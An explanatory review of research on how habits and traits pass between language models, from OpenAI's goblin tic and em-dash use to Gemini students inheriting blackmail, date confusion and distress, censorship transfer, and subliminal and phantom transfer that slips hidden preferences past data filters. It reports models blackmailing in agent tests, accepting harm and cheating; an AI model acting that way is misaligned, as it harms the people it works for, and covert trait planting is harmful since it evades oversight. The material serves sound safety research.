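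OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is the most natural reading, although something else in the training could have raised both rates. A controlled experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a simpler way to study how such a habit spreads. Researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 10,000 ordinary prompts, along with the opening line of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin. They kept the answers that included one as supervised fine-tuning data. In one example, a user asks for the time in Perth and the answer mentions the ancient wisdom of the goblins. Training a model on this data can show whether a habit learned in one context appears in another, but not whether OpenAI's reward created the habit.

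The habit could then pass to the next model through rollouts reused as SFT data. That model would begin reinforcement learning already mentioning goblins more often than its predecessor had, and might add still more mentions to the next dataset. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

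GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased again over GPT-5.4. The model may have inherited the habit through its SFT data, or training may have selected for it again, because OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause and may have reused the same reward. A habit that depends on the reward should fade once developers remove that reward, but inherited text can keep a habit going without it.

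### Where the first goblins came from

The reward could only amplify goblins that the model already mentioned occasionally. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and a linguistics blogger's chat logs support this. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first "gremlin" to a November 2024 chat with GPT-4o and the first "goblin" to March 2025. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they make it unlikely that the habit began with people calling GPT-5 a "research goblin", as some readers suggested, because GPT-5 came out months later.

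Ace Linguist suspects that the words came from Tumblr, a blogging site whose users call themselves goblins and gremlins, and notes that OpenAI reportedly arranged to train on Tumblr text in 2024. The words may also have come from programmers. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quoted an old Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system" collects what the user types. The models could therefore have first learned the metaphors from web text, even though a reward later made them more common.

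Before OpenAI published its explanation, outsiders had trouble reproducing the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT models, ten times each, for their favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, and GPT-5.5 never did. When the models were invited to talk about fantasy and adventure, only two of 50 answers mentioned goblins. *Goblin Mode* took this as evidence that training from human feedback was not the cause, which was reasonable but probably wrong.

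Those questions gave the models little reason to use a metaphor, and the writer ran all the models at high reasoning effort. Arena, a site where people compare models, did find that GPT-5.5 used the creature words more than earlier models. The increase was clearest when the model was not reasoning at length.

### The repair and later models

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers fell. Users were no longer sending the prompt that brought out most of the goblins, so the drop did not require any change to the model's weights. For future models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words.

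These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction that suppressed the habit without training it out of the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction made an exception when the creatures were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command for removing the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back.

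Newer models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). No one appears to have published a count of creature words for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The habit could have passed to GPT-6 Astra through synthetic data from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, unless the filters stopped it. A filter for particular words may miss the tendency that produces them.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions and suggests a prompt listing expressions to avoid. None of the listed expressions mentions goblins or other creatures, which is some indirect evidence that creature metaphors are no longer a prominent complaint.

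### "Delve" and the em dash

The same list does include "delve", which readers have associated with ChatGPT for years. The cause of that habit is still disputed. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from the first half of each. The post-trained version used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base version and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. Post-training probably caused the change, but this comparison can't separate the effect of training on example answers from that of training on people's preferences.

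Juzek and Ward tested the preferences by recruiting 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts generated from the same keywords, one with many of the words that post-training had made more common and one with few. After the researchers excluded careless responses, 52.4% of choices were for the abstract with more of these words.

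Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, but their main test treats 4,039 choices as independent even though each person made up to 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and abstracts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. A small preference could still have a large effect if training amplified it, but this is weak evidence that the preference exists.

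The experiment also provides little evidence about "delve" itself, because the researchers left out abstracts containing it. In their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants tended to dislike texts with that word, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. Juzek and Ward leave open whether raters' age, dialect or hurried reading could explain a preference for such words. In an October 2026 review of the research, Wu and colleagues still considered the mechanism unsettled.

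The em dash is another supposed sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 chat models for essays on everyday topics and compared the results with eight published essays by people. Freeburg also compared one Llama model with its base version.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 |
| People | 3.23 (0.33 to 17.12 in individual essays) |
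| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0 |

Freeburg proposes that the habit comes from *markdown*, a way of typing headings and lists in plain text that is common on programmers' websites. Markdown uses hyphens to mark boundaries between parts of a document. A model told to write plain prose must drop headings and lists but can still mark a boundary with an em dash. When Freeburg gave this instruction, nearly all the markdown disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words.

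This result fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the em dash isn't part of markdown. A direct test would require training models with different amounts of markdown. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) suggests professionally edited prose as another possible source, perhaps together with rewards for setting ideas apart clearly. The differences between companies' models suggest that post-training strongly affects the rate. The Llama comparison adds little, since the base version's figure is based on only a handful of dashes in ten samples.

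### Applying the five tests

Training can select a habit that isn't useful. The goblin metaphors scored well on the Nerdy reward, but that reward produced them, so the score isn't evidence that they were good. For the same reason, similarity scores shaped by the genetic code can't show that the code is good. A stray goblin is at best harmless when judged by, for example, how clearly an answer explains a bug. Some users who wanted jokes enjoyed the creatures, so they had some value in playful conversations, but that doesn't justify using them elsewhere.

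Investigators could test whether "goblin" was special by replacing it with random alternatives and scoring the answers with the same reward. Without that test, the best clue is that raccoons and pigeons also became tics, which suggests that the choice of creature was fairly arbitrary. The effect of small changes is easier to judge, because deleting an irrelevant metaphor from a technical answer removes a distraction without losing any information.

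The historical evidence is much better for the goblin metaphors than for GPT-2's splitting rule or the first chat templates, because OpenAI could examine the reward and the training data. The metaphors look like a by-product of rewarding playfulness, just as the genetic code's error tolerance may be a by-product of how the code grew. It is still uncertain where the first goblin metaphors came from, but that matters less for explaining why they later became more common.

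Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that removing the habit made a model less capable, and no software depended on it. The habit was therefore entrenched for a few model releases but was not a frozen accident. The main obstacle to removing it was that OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it understood what was wrong with the earlier models.

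## Traits that Gemini and Gemma models pass to their students

OpenAI tried to stop its later models from mentioning goblins by filtering creature words from the training data. Researchers have found that this kind of filtering often fails for other habits. A student model can pick up a habit from a teacher's answers even after the developer deletes the answers that visibly show it. A teacher's behaviour that appears in students trained on its outputs is called a *hereditary trait*. Much of the evidence concerns Google's Gemini models, which it offers as a service, and its Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download.

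### How much supervised fine-tuning determines

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions made by giving the base models supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unnecessary refusals, harmful requests, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones.

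The researchers had not expected this, and they limit the claim to current Gemini models. It probably doesn't hold for every company, since OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a reward used in reinforcement learning. A habit that a reward strengthened in one model can also pass to the next through SFT data, as may have happened with the goblins, and it would then look like a product of SFT.

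### Three traits and seven explanations

In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published an informal study of three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone.

| Trait | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | A user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong | Average intensity of negative emotion, from 0 to 10 |
| Date confusion | The model summarises documents dated 2026 (800 prompts) | Share of answers that doubt the year is really 2026 |
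| Blackmail | The model handles a company's email and finds messages about an affair | Share of runs in which it uses them as a threat |

The blackmail test is a modified version of one from Anthropic, and Engels and Nanda call the scenario highly contrived. They listed seven reasons why a trait might survive when a developer filters the SFT data:

| Hypothesis | Why the trait survives |
|---|---|
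| Simple generalisation | The filter misses mild examples |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated text carries the trait between models that started from the same weights |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it has already read how Gemini behaves |
| Persona from post-training | The remaining answers still suggest an assistant that would have the trait |
| Underspecification | The SFT data don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining |
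| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause the trait whoever answers them |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait |

### Swapping the teacher

To narrow the list, Engels and Nanda held the prompts fixed and changed the model that answered them. They took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data for OLMo 3, whose SFT version doesn't show any of the three traits as strongly. The original answers in that data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Engels and Nanda generated three more sets of answers, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

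The student trained on Gemini's answers still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail, while the student trained on OLMo's answers did neither. These students differed only in the answers they were trained on, so neither the prompts nor pretraining can be the whole cause of the two traits. The results for Kimi and GLM support the same conclusion. Subliminal learning is also unlikely to explain the traits, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

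A student's score tended to follow its teacher's, but only loosely. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers and committed blackmail more often. If students only copied their teachers' traits, none should have scored higher than its teacher.

Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Google's SFT prompts with OLMo's, and it made little difference which model answered them. The cause may be something in Google's prompts, or in Gemini's answers to those prompts. Pretraining seems to matter too, since Gemini's base model showed more distress than OLMo's after both were trained on the same OLMo data.

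### Deleting answers and replacing them

Engels and Nanda then looked for the answers responsible. A grading model picked out 734 of the 10,000 prompts for which the Gemini or OLMo answer mentioned a date. The researchers trained four students that differed in how they treated this group:

| The 734 date-related prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Yes |
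| Deleted | OLMo's answers | No |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts removed the trait, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, with 540 prompts on which either model had played a role.

Suppose one of the 734 prompts asks for a summary of a report dated March 2026. Gemini questions the date in its answer, while OLMo simply summarises the report. If the developer deletes the prompt, the student has no example of how to treat such a report and must extrapolate from Gemini's other answers. If the developer replaces Gemini's answer with OLMo's, the student learns to accept the date. Engels and Nanda acknowledge that replacing an answer changes a model more than removing one does. The failure of deletion to remove the trait therefore shows only that the remaining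 answers were enough to produce it, not that the deleted answers were harmless.

It matters a great deal which answers the developer replaces. If every answer had the same influence, a student trained on a share p of Gemini answers would score

p × (score with all Gemini answers) + (1 − p) × (score with all OLMo answers)

Replacing the 734 date-related answers from Gemini had a far larger effect than replacing 734 random ones should have. When Engels and Nanda mixed the answers at random, date confusion changed smoothly with the share from Gemini. For example, if the all-Gemini student doubted the date in 50% of tests and the all-OLMo student never did, replacing a random 734 of Gemini's answers should lower the rate only to about 46%.

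Blackmail was less tied to one group of prompts, since nearly every group the researchers tried affected it. Even adding Gemini's answers to 89 safety-dataset prompts that Gemini or OLMo had refused raised the blackmail rate, though these made up less than 1% of the data. Engels and Nanda suspect that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student that picks up this tendency picks up the blackmail too. However, the blackmail scores were noisy and the researchers mostly guessed which groups to try, so they may have missed better explanations.

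In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that deleting training examples also fails to remove milder habits. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including arguing both sides of a question, leaning to the political left and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every example for its likely influence on each habit, deleted the top 10% or 25% and trained again. This seldom worked better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", but the model told users that their feelings were valid just as often after the top 10% were deleted.

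The scoring methods worked when the harmful examples had a narrow, known source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mix of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave harmful answers 19% of the time. A judge model found 97% of the bad advice, and deleting what it flagged brought the rate of harmful answers to zero. Refusal was also fairly easy to filter out, which is consistent with developers' success in removing ChatGPT's refusals from open datasets.

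Training on coding problems alone was enough to produce some of the other habits, including the political leaning. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned them from assistant-like text late in pretraining, so that almost any chat training would bring them out. Deletion worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model that had not been trained on this text. They used only 1% of the full SFT data, and only about half of the resulting model's answers were usable, so the effects could differ in a fully trained model.

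### Conmy's replication with open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Gemini experiments, because Google doesn't release Gemini's weights. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) therefore used public models and 20,000 prompts of the same kinds as OLMo's. Generating the answers for the distress experiment cost about $3, and one training run cost about $30. Conmy's *Hereditary Weights* provides 77 sets of trained weights for others to check.

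For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which used it nearly every time in a version of the test where the model's goals conflict with the company's. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter chat model.

| Nemotron's training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond Nvidia's own | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
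| Gemma's answers, with the 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Three repeat runs on all of Gemma's answers gave blackmail rates between 21% and 31%. Deletion therefore made no detectable difference, but the drop to 8.7% is much too large to be run-to-run noise. Some of the trait remained, since Qwen3.5-9B, which supplied the replacement answers, committed blackmail in only 2% of its own tests.

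The same teacher did not pass blackmail on to a smaller student, the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, whose blackmail rate stayed at 0% to 1% after training on Gemma's answers. In one run it filed the emails about the affair under "Personal - Ignore". Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller still, stayed at about 3% or below, but nearly half of its answers in one version of the test were gibberish, so that result is little evidence of its inclinations. Conmy doubts the obvious explanation for Nemotron's different result, greater skill with tools, because Nemotron and Qwen both used the email tool inconsistently and both engaged with the scenario.

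Conmy's result for distress partly conflicts with the Gemini result. Qwen3.5-9B's base model showed more distress after training on answers from Gemma 3 27B than after training on Llama's, so the teacher did matter here. The results may differ because Conmy deliberately chose a teacher known for distress. The student's distress was mild, averaging 0.68 out of 10 after a judge had removed 1,011 answers with any hint of negative emotion, although a few replies were dramatic ("My mind is going around the drain").

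A stricter filter removed 1,988 answers but lowered the average only to 0.63. Most of the additional answers it removed had scored 1 or 2 out of 10, so they were the mild examples a filter might miss. If such examples were sustaining the trait, removing them should have lowered the average more, though even milder ones may have remained.

### Fresh answers and paraphrases

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether developers can remove a teacher's traits from its answers by having another model reword them. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that they had trained in opposite directions. In tests where an AI agent must choose between its objective and human safety, one version tended to accept harm and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both versions and two comparison versions had answered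 correctly. They trained three students from other model lines on the answers.

Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of tests after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The difference persisted when a third model paraphrased the answers before training, in all nine combinations of paraphraser and student. Replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with fresh ones from the original Qwen3-32B made the student more cautious. Paraphrasing may have been less effective because it keeps the first teacher's reasoning and choice of content.

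The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher, and one of the three students showed almost none. Some teachers evidently pass on a trait more readily than others. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports a similar difference between teachers for names. A base model claimed to be Claude in 3% of answers after training on human-written text and in more than half after training on text written by Claude. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 had little such effect.

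### Does political censorship pass to students?

Chinese models often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or repeat the government's account. Conmy used Qwen3.5-9B as a teacher because it denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on such subjects. The student, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training. Only four of the 20,000 training items touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and the student denied about 35% of the facts even when trained without them.

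The comparison with untrained Llama somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a base model often fails to answer questions and so has fewer chances to deny anything. Conmy's next step, which added 660 prompts about China to the training data, gives stronger evidence. The rate of denial rose to 48% when the answers to these prompts came from Qwen and fell to about 5% when they came from Gemma 3 27B. Here too, supplying different answers on the subject worked after deletion had failed.

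CTGT, a company that adapts models for regulated industries, found no transfer of censorship when it used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*). The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100 for censorship. The gap between the two scores in a pair shows whether a model avoids Chinese subjects in particular, rather than difficult subjects in general.

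| Model | Average gap on the 76 political pairs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | +0.3 |

The matched pairs measure censorship better than a simple count of refusals would, but the training gave censorship little opportunity to spread. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a discussion of the study, cgorlla of CTGT explains that the method inserts a hint where the student makes a mistake and trains the student on about the next 100 tokens. A passage that a reader quoted from the write-up lists 176 such examples. At 100 tokens each, that is fewer than 18,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the 18 million that Gemma wrote for Conmy's distress experiment.

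| | Conmy | Yu and colleagues | Tang and Yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Censorship | Censorship | Willingness to accept harm |
| Student | Small base model | Large chat model | Three small chat models |
| Subjects in the training data | General | Finance | Science |
| Text the student learns from | Whole answers to about 20,000 prompts | Short corrections, apparently fewer than 200 | Whole answers, from a pool of 16,364 questions |
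| Did the trait pass? | Yes | No | Yes, but unevenly |

Several readers in that discussion argued that finance is too remote from politics. Tang and Yen's results count against this as a full explanation, since their science questions had nothing to do with safety either. Their students, like Nemotron, were chat models, so having finished post-training doesn't protect a model by itself. The most likely reason for CTGT's result is therefore the amount of text, though the student's size or the method could also have contributed. Yu and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS improved just as much at finance when it learned from its own corrected reasoning, so DeepSeek may have taught the student very little. Varying the amount of DeepSeek's text while keeping the same student would show whether the amount explains the result.

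*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 persists in models distilled from it. A researcher would have to check that the students weren't already censored, because Conmy found a good deal of censorship in Qwen3.5-9B's base model before any distillation.

According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT's result strengthens the case for American companies to use Chinese models or distil from them. The evidence supports this for brief training on a narrow subject, but it is much less reassuring about a base model trained on a Chinese model's answers on every subject.

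### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' *persona selection model* describes the assistant as one of many characters a base model can simulate. They argue that each training example makes the model favour the characters that would have given the answer it contains. One of their examples is a model trained to write insecure code, which then also expresses a wish to harm people. A person who would secretly sabotage code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, writing it doesn't imply malice, and the wider misbehaviour doesn't appear.

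The idea resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. For two possible characters, A and B,

P(B | data) / P(A | data) = P(B) / P(A) × Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, B) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, A)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the answer in the training data, and the product runs over all the examples. Suppose that A accepts dates and B doubts them, that they start out equally likely, and that each of 1,000 ordinary answers from Gemini is 1% more likely to come from B. The odds in favour of B are then 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000 to 1, without a single answer about dates. Deleting the date-related prompts leaves these odds unchanged. But if the developer adds answers that accept a date, and each is half as likely to come from B, 15 of them are enough to make A the more likely character.

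This is a simplification, since training adjusts weights and doesn't calculate odds between two characters, but it shows how replacement could succeed where deletion fails. It also fits Rosser and Lee's finding that coding problems can bring out political opinions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim that the characters exist before post-training, reporting that internal patterns corresponding to personality traits appear early in OLMo 3's pretraining and remain stable.

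Engels and Nanda point out that the three traits did not rise and fall together, as they would have under the simplest version of the theory, in which students adopt one "Gemini" character with all its traits. Conmy tested whether Qwen became distressed because it had come to identify as Gemma and had learned that Google's models are prone to distress. Removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped Qwen from identifying as Gemma but left it just as distressed.

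A looser version of the theory, in which students adopt a few traits that tend to occur together, is still plausible. Engels and Nanda regard the smooth increase in date confusion as mild evidence for it, but the increase would look the same if each answer had a small separate effect and no character were involved. They leave open whether ordinary generalisation from mild examples explains the rest. The theory is more useful for explaining where distress comes from. Marks and colleagues note that Gemini models express anguish over difficult coding tasks even though this doesn't improve their performance, and suggest that the models are predicting how a person would react.

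*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a possible remedy that doesn't require identifying which answers to replace. When researchers updated only a model's last three layers, it could learn the intended behaviour without the unsafe behaviour spreading to other subjects. They didn't design this method for inherited traits, but it would be natural to try it on them.

### What the five tests say about traits nobody chose

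Random alternatives are hard to define for a trait such as distress, but other teachers' answers to the same prompts make a good comparison set. Gemini's answers did worse than those on date confusion and blackmail. In the test of small changes, deleting 5% to 7% of the prompts had almost no effect, but replacing the answers to the same prompts removed the trait. A developer who had tried only deletion could have wrongly concluded that the trait was entrenched.

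The cost function matters mainly because traits come in groups. Nobody wants a model that blackmails people, but many users want one that can play a role in a story. If Engels and Nanda are right that blackmail follows from role-play, a developer who trains out all role-play would also remove an ability that users want. Doubting that the year is 2026 is also less absurd than it looks in a model that has seen little text from that year, but it becomes a fault once people use the model in 2026.

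The experiments show that students got these traits from a teacher's answers, but not how the first teacher acquired them. The traits look like by-products, since no developer had a reason to ask for them and no software depends on them.

These traits also don't seem to be frozen accidents. In Tang and Yen's experiment, replacing some of the teacher's answers didn't significantly reduce accuracy. Training a finished student on preferences was less thorough. It raised harm avoidance in Granite 4.1 8B from 28% to 66%, but a student of the unmodified teacher reached 73% with the same training. The larger obstacle is knowing which answers to replace. The link between blackmail and role-play wasn't obvious in advance. Engels found it only by testing different parts of the SFT data and noticing that one part with a lot of role-play had an unusually large effect.

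## Transfer through data that shows no sign of the trait

When a student model picks up a trait from filtered answers, the filter may have missed mild examples of the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made that explanation much less likely by training students only on numbers. A student trained on number lists from a teacher that favored owls still came to favor owls. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, and the Nature Asia press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), calls for more thorough safety checks when developers build models.

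### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A request might list 847, 570 and 649 and ask the model to add up to ten more numbers without explaining them. The researchers discarded replies that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the owl prompt. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

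Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no owl prompt showed no such change, so training on numbers was not enough to cause it. Shuffling the numbers within each reply also removed the effect, which means it depended on their order and not only on how often each appeared.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references to the trait, according to Scientific American. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to traits better than chance. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* adds that the trait still passed through examples the researchers had checked by hand.

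*Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the result from preferences to skills and behavior. A student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated text from a better teacher. Other students, trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀, and that one small training step moves the teacher's weights by d. On any input x, the teacher's outputs change by about J(x)d, where J(x) is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. The student then takes one small step to bring its own outputs on x closer to the teacher's. If the measure of closeness is squared difference, the student's weights move by

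s = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two movements together gives

s · d = η ‖J(x) d‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative for any x. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction unless that change has no effect on the outputs for x. If d increased the teacher's preference for owls, s will tend to increase the student's too, even when x is a list of numbers.

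A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows the arithmetic. Its number output is a + 2b and its liking for owls is 3a + b. Training for owls raises a by 0.3 and b by 0.1, which also raises the number output by 0.5. A student with the same formulas takes a small step towards the new number output, raising a by 0.05 and b by 0.1, so its liking for owls rises by 0.25.

Suppose that another student computes numbers in the same way, but its liking for owls is a − 2b. The same step lowers its liking for owls by 0.15. In a real network, the starting weights play the role of these formulas, because they determine which weights affect both numbers and liking for owls. A student with different starting weights may come to like owls more, less or the same amount. It is like a cell that takes up a gene from a species with a different genetic code.

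*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and treats the teacher as practically a random network that turns a preference into a pattern of numbers. Only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from the pattern. This would also explain why paraphrasing the data destroys the effect, and perhaps why preferences for some animals transfer much better than preferences for others.

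*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of the thousands that follow in the experiment. A teacher that has moved further from the shared starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. However, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that in small image classifiers the alignment persisted over many steps and contributed to the transfer.

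The owl teacher was also only given a prompt, while the theorem applies to a teacher whose weights have changed. Blank and colleagues (2026) help connect the two cases in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar list on its own. This can't be the full explanation, since in *Beyond Owls* the best such list raised letter-counting accuracy only to 48.8%.

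### Tests with other starting weights

The theorem does not predict transfer between models with unrelated starting weights, and it mostly does not occur. Training Alibaba's Qwen on numbers generated by GPT-4o produced almost no effect. The trait did sometimes pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which would make sense if OpenAI built both from the same weights. But researchers have since reported a few cases of transfer between model families.

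Small networks allow a cleaner test because researchers can set the starting weights. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) describes a student network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's outputs on pure noise, with no digits in its training data. This worked only when the student started with the teacher's initial weights.

A reinforcement learning experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Kim and Choi trained a student only on its own outputs, which a judge model with a hidden preference had scored, and the student acquired the preference through the scores. Judges with the same preference but built on another model favoured different strings, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them. The same happened with judges built from different data, so matching starting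 weights may not be enough.

Transfer also depends on how the developer trains the student. Blank and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights and found no transfer when they adjusted all the weights. They did find it when they used *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Transfer also required an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the size of the step for each weight. Plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well but did not pass on the trait.

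### Phantom transfer

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported a related effect that does transfer between model families. They told a teacher model to feel warmly about Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns for that subject, or that a judge model flagged for any sign of approval. Student models trained on the remaining answers often named the subject when asked for a favourite leader, religion or place.

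The teacher for the students below was Google's Gemma 3 12B. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction scored zero.

| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

If shared weights were responsible, one would not expect Qwen to take up Reagan so much more readily than Google's own Gemma 4.

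A commenter on *subliminal learning across models*, where the researchers first described the effect, objected that it was "subtle generalization" rather than subliminal learning. Answers from the Stalin-loving teacher kept using the phrase "forging ahead", and the New York teacher suggested more public transport as a remedy for climate change. Some students of the Stalin teacher preferred Lenin, and some students of the Catholic teacher preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. These mistakes fit the objection because they suggest that the students had picked up a cluster of related ideas. Another commenter showed Claude Opus 4.5 samples of the data and explained the experiment, and it guessed several of the subjects, though not Catholicism or Reagan.

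Draganov and colleagues gave a judge model a full description of the method and the subject, and had it remove anything that might be related. It removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. In a separate test, another model reworded every answer. Neither measure reliably stopped the transfer. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, they say they don't know what carries the preference. Answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, carried much more of it than answers to narrow requests, though those seemed to carry some too.

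| | Number lists | Phantom transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses model families | Rarely | Usually |
| Survives paraphrasing | No | Yes |
| Can a model find the trait in the data? | No better than chance | Sometimes |

The researchers suggested that both effects could result from the same process, in which many tiny influences add up. A commenter replied that the associations have different sources. If tweed is more popular in Britain than elsewhere, any model trained on enough human writing can connect the two. An association that exists only inside one model can't affect a student model that lacks it. The training may still work the same way in both cases, but models from four companies most likely share an association because they were all trained on human text.

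*Covert Influence Between Language Models* supports this division. A score based on recognisable personality features tracked the hidden influence in ordinary prose but not at all in numbers. The influence in numbers was therefore the hardest for people to detect, and it was also the hardest to pass between model families.

### Finding a planted trait

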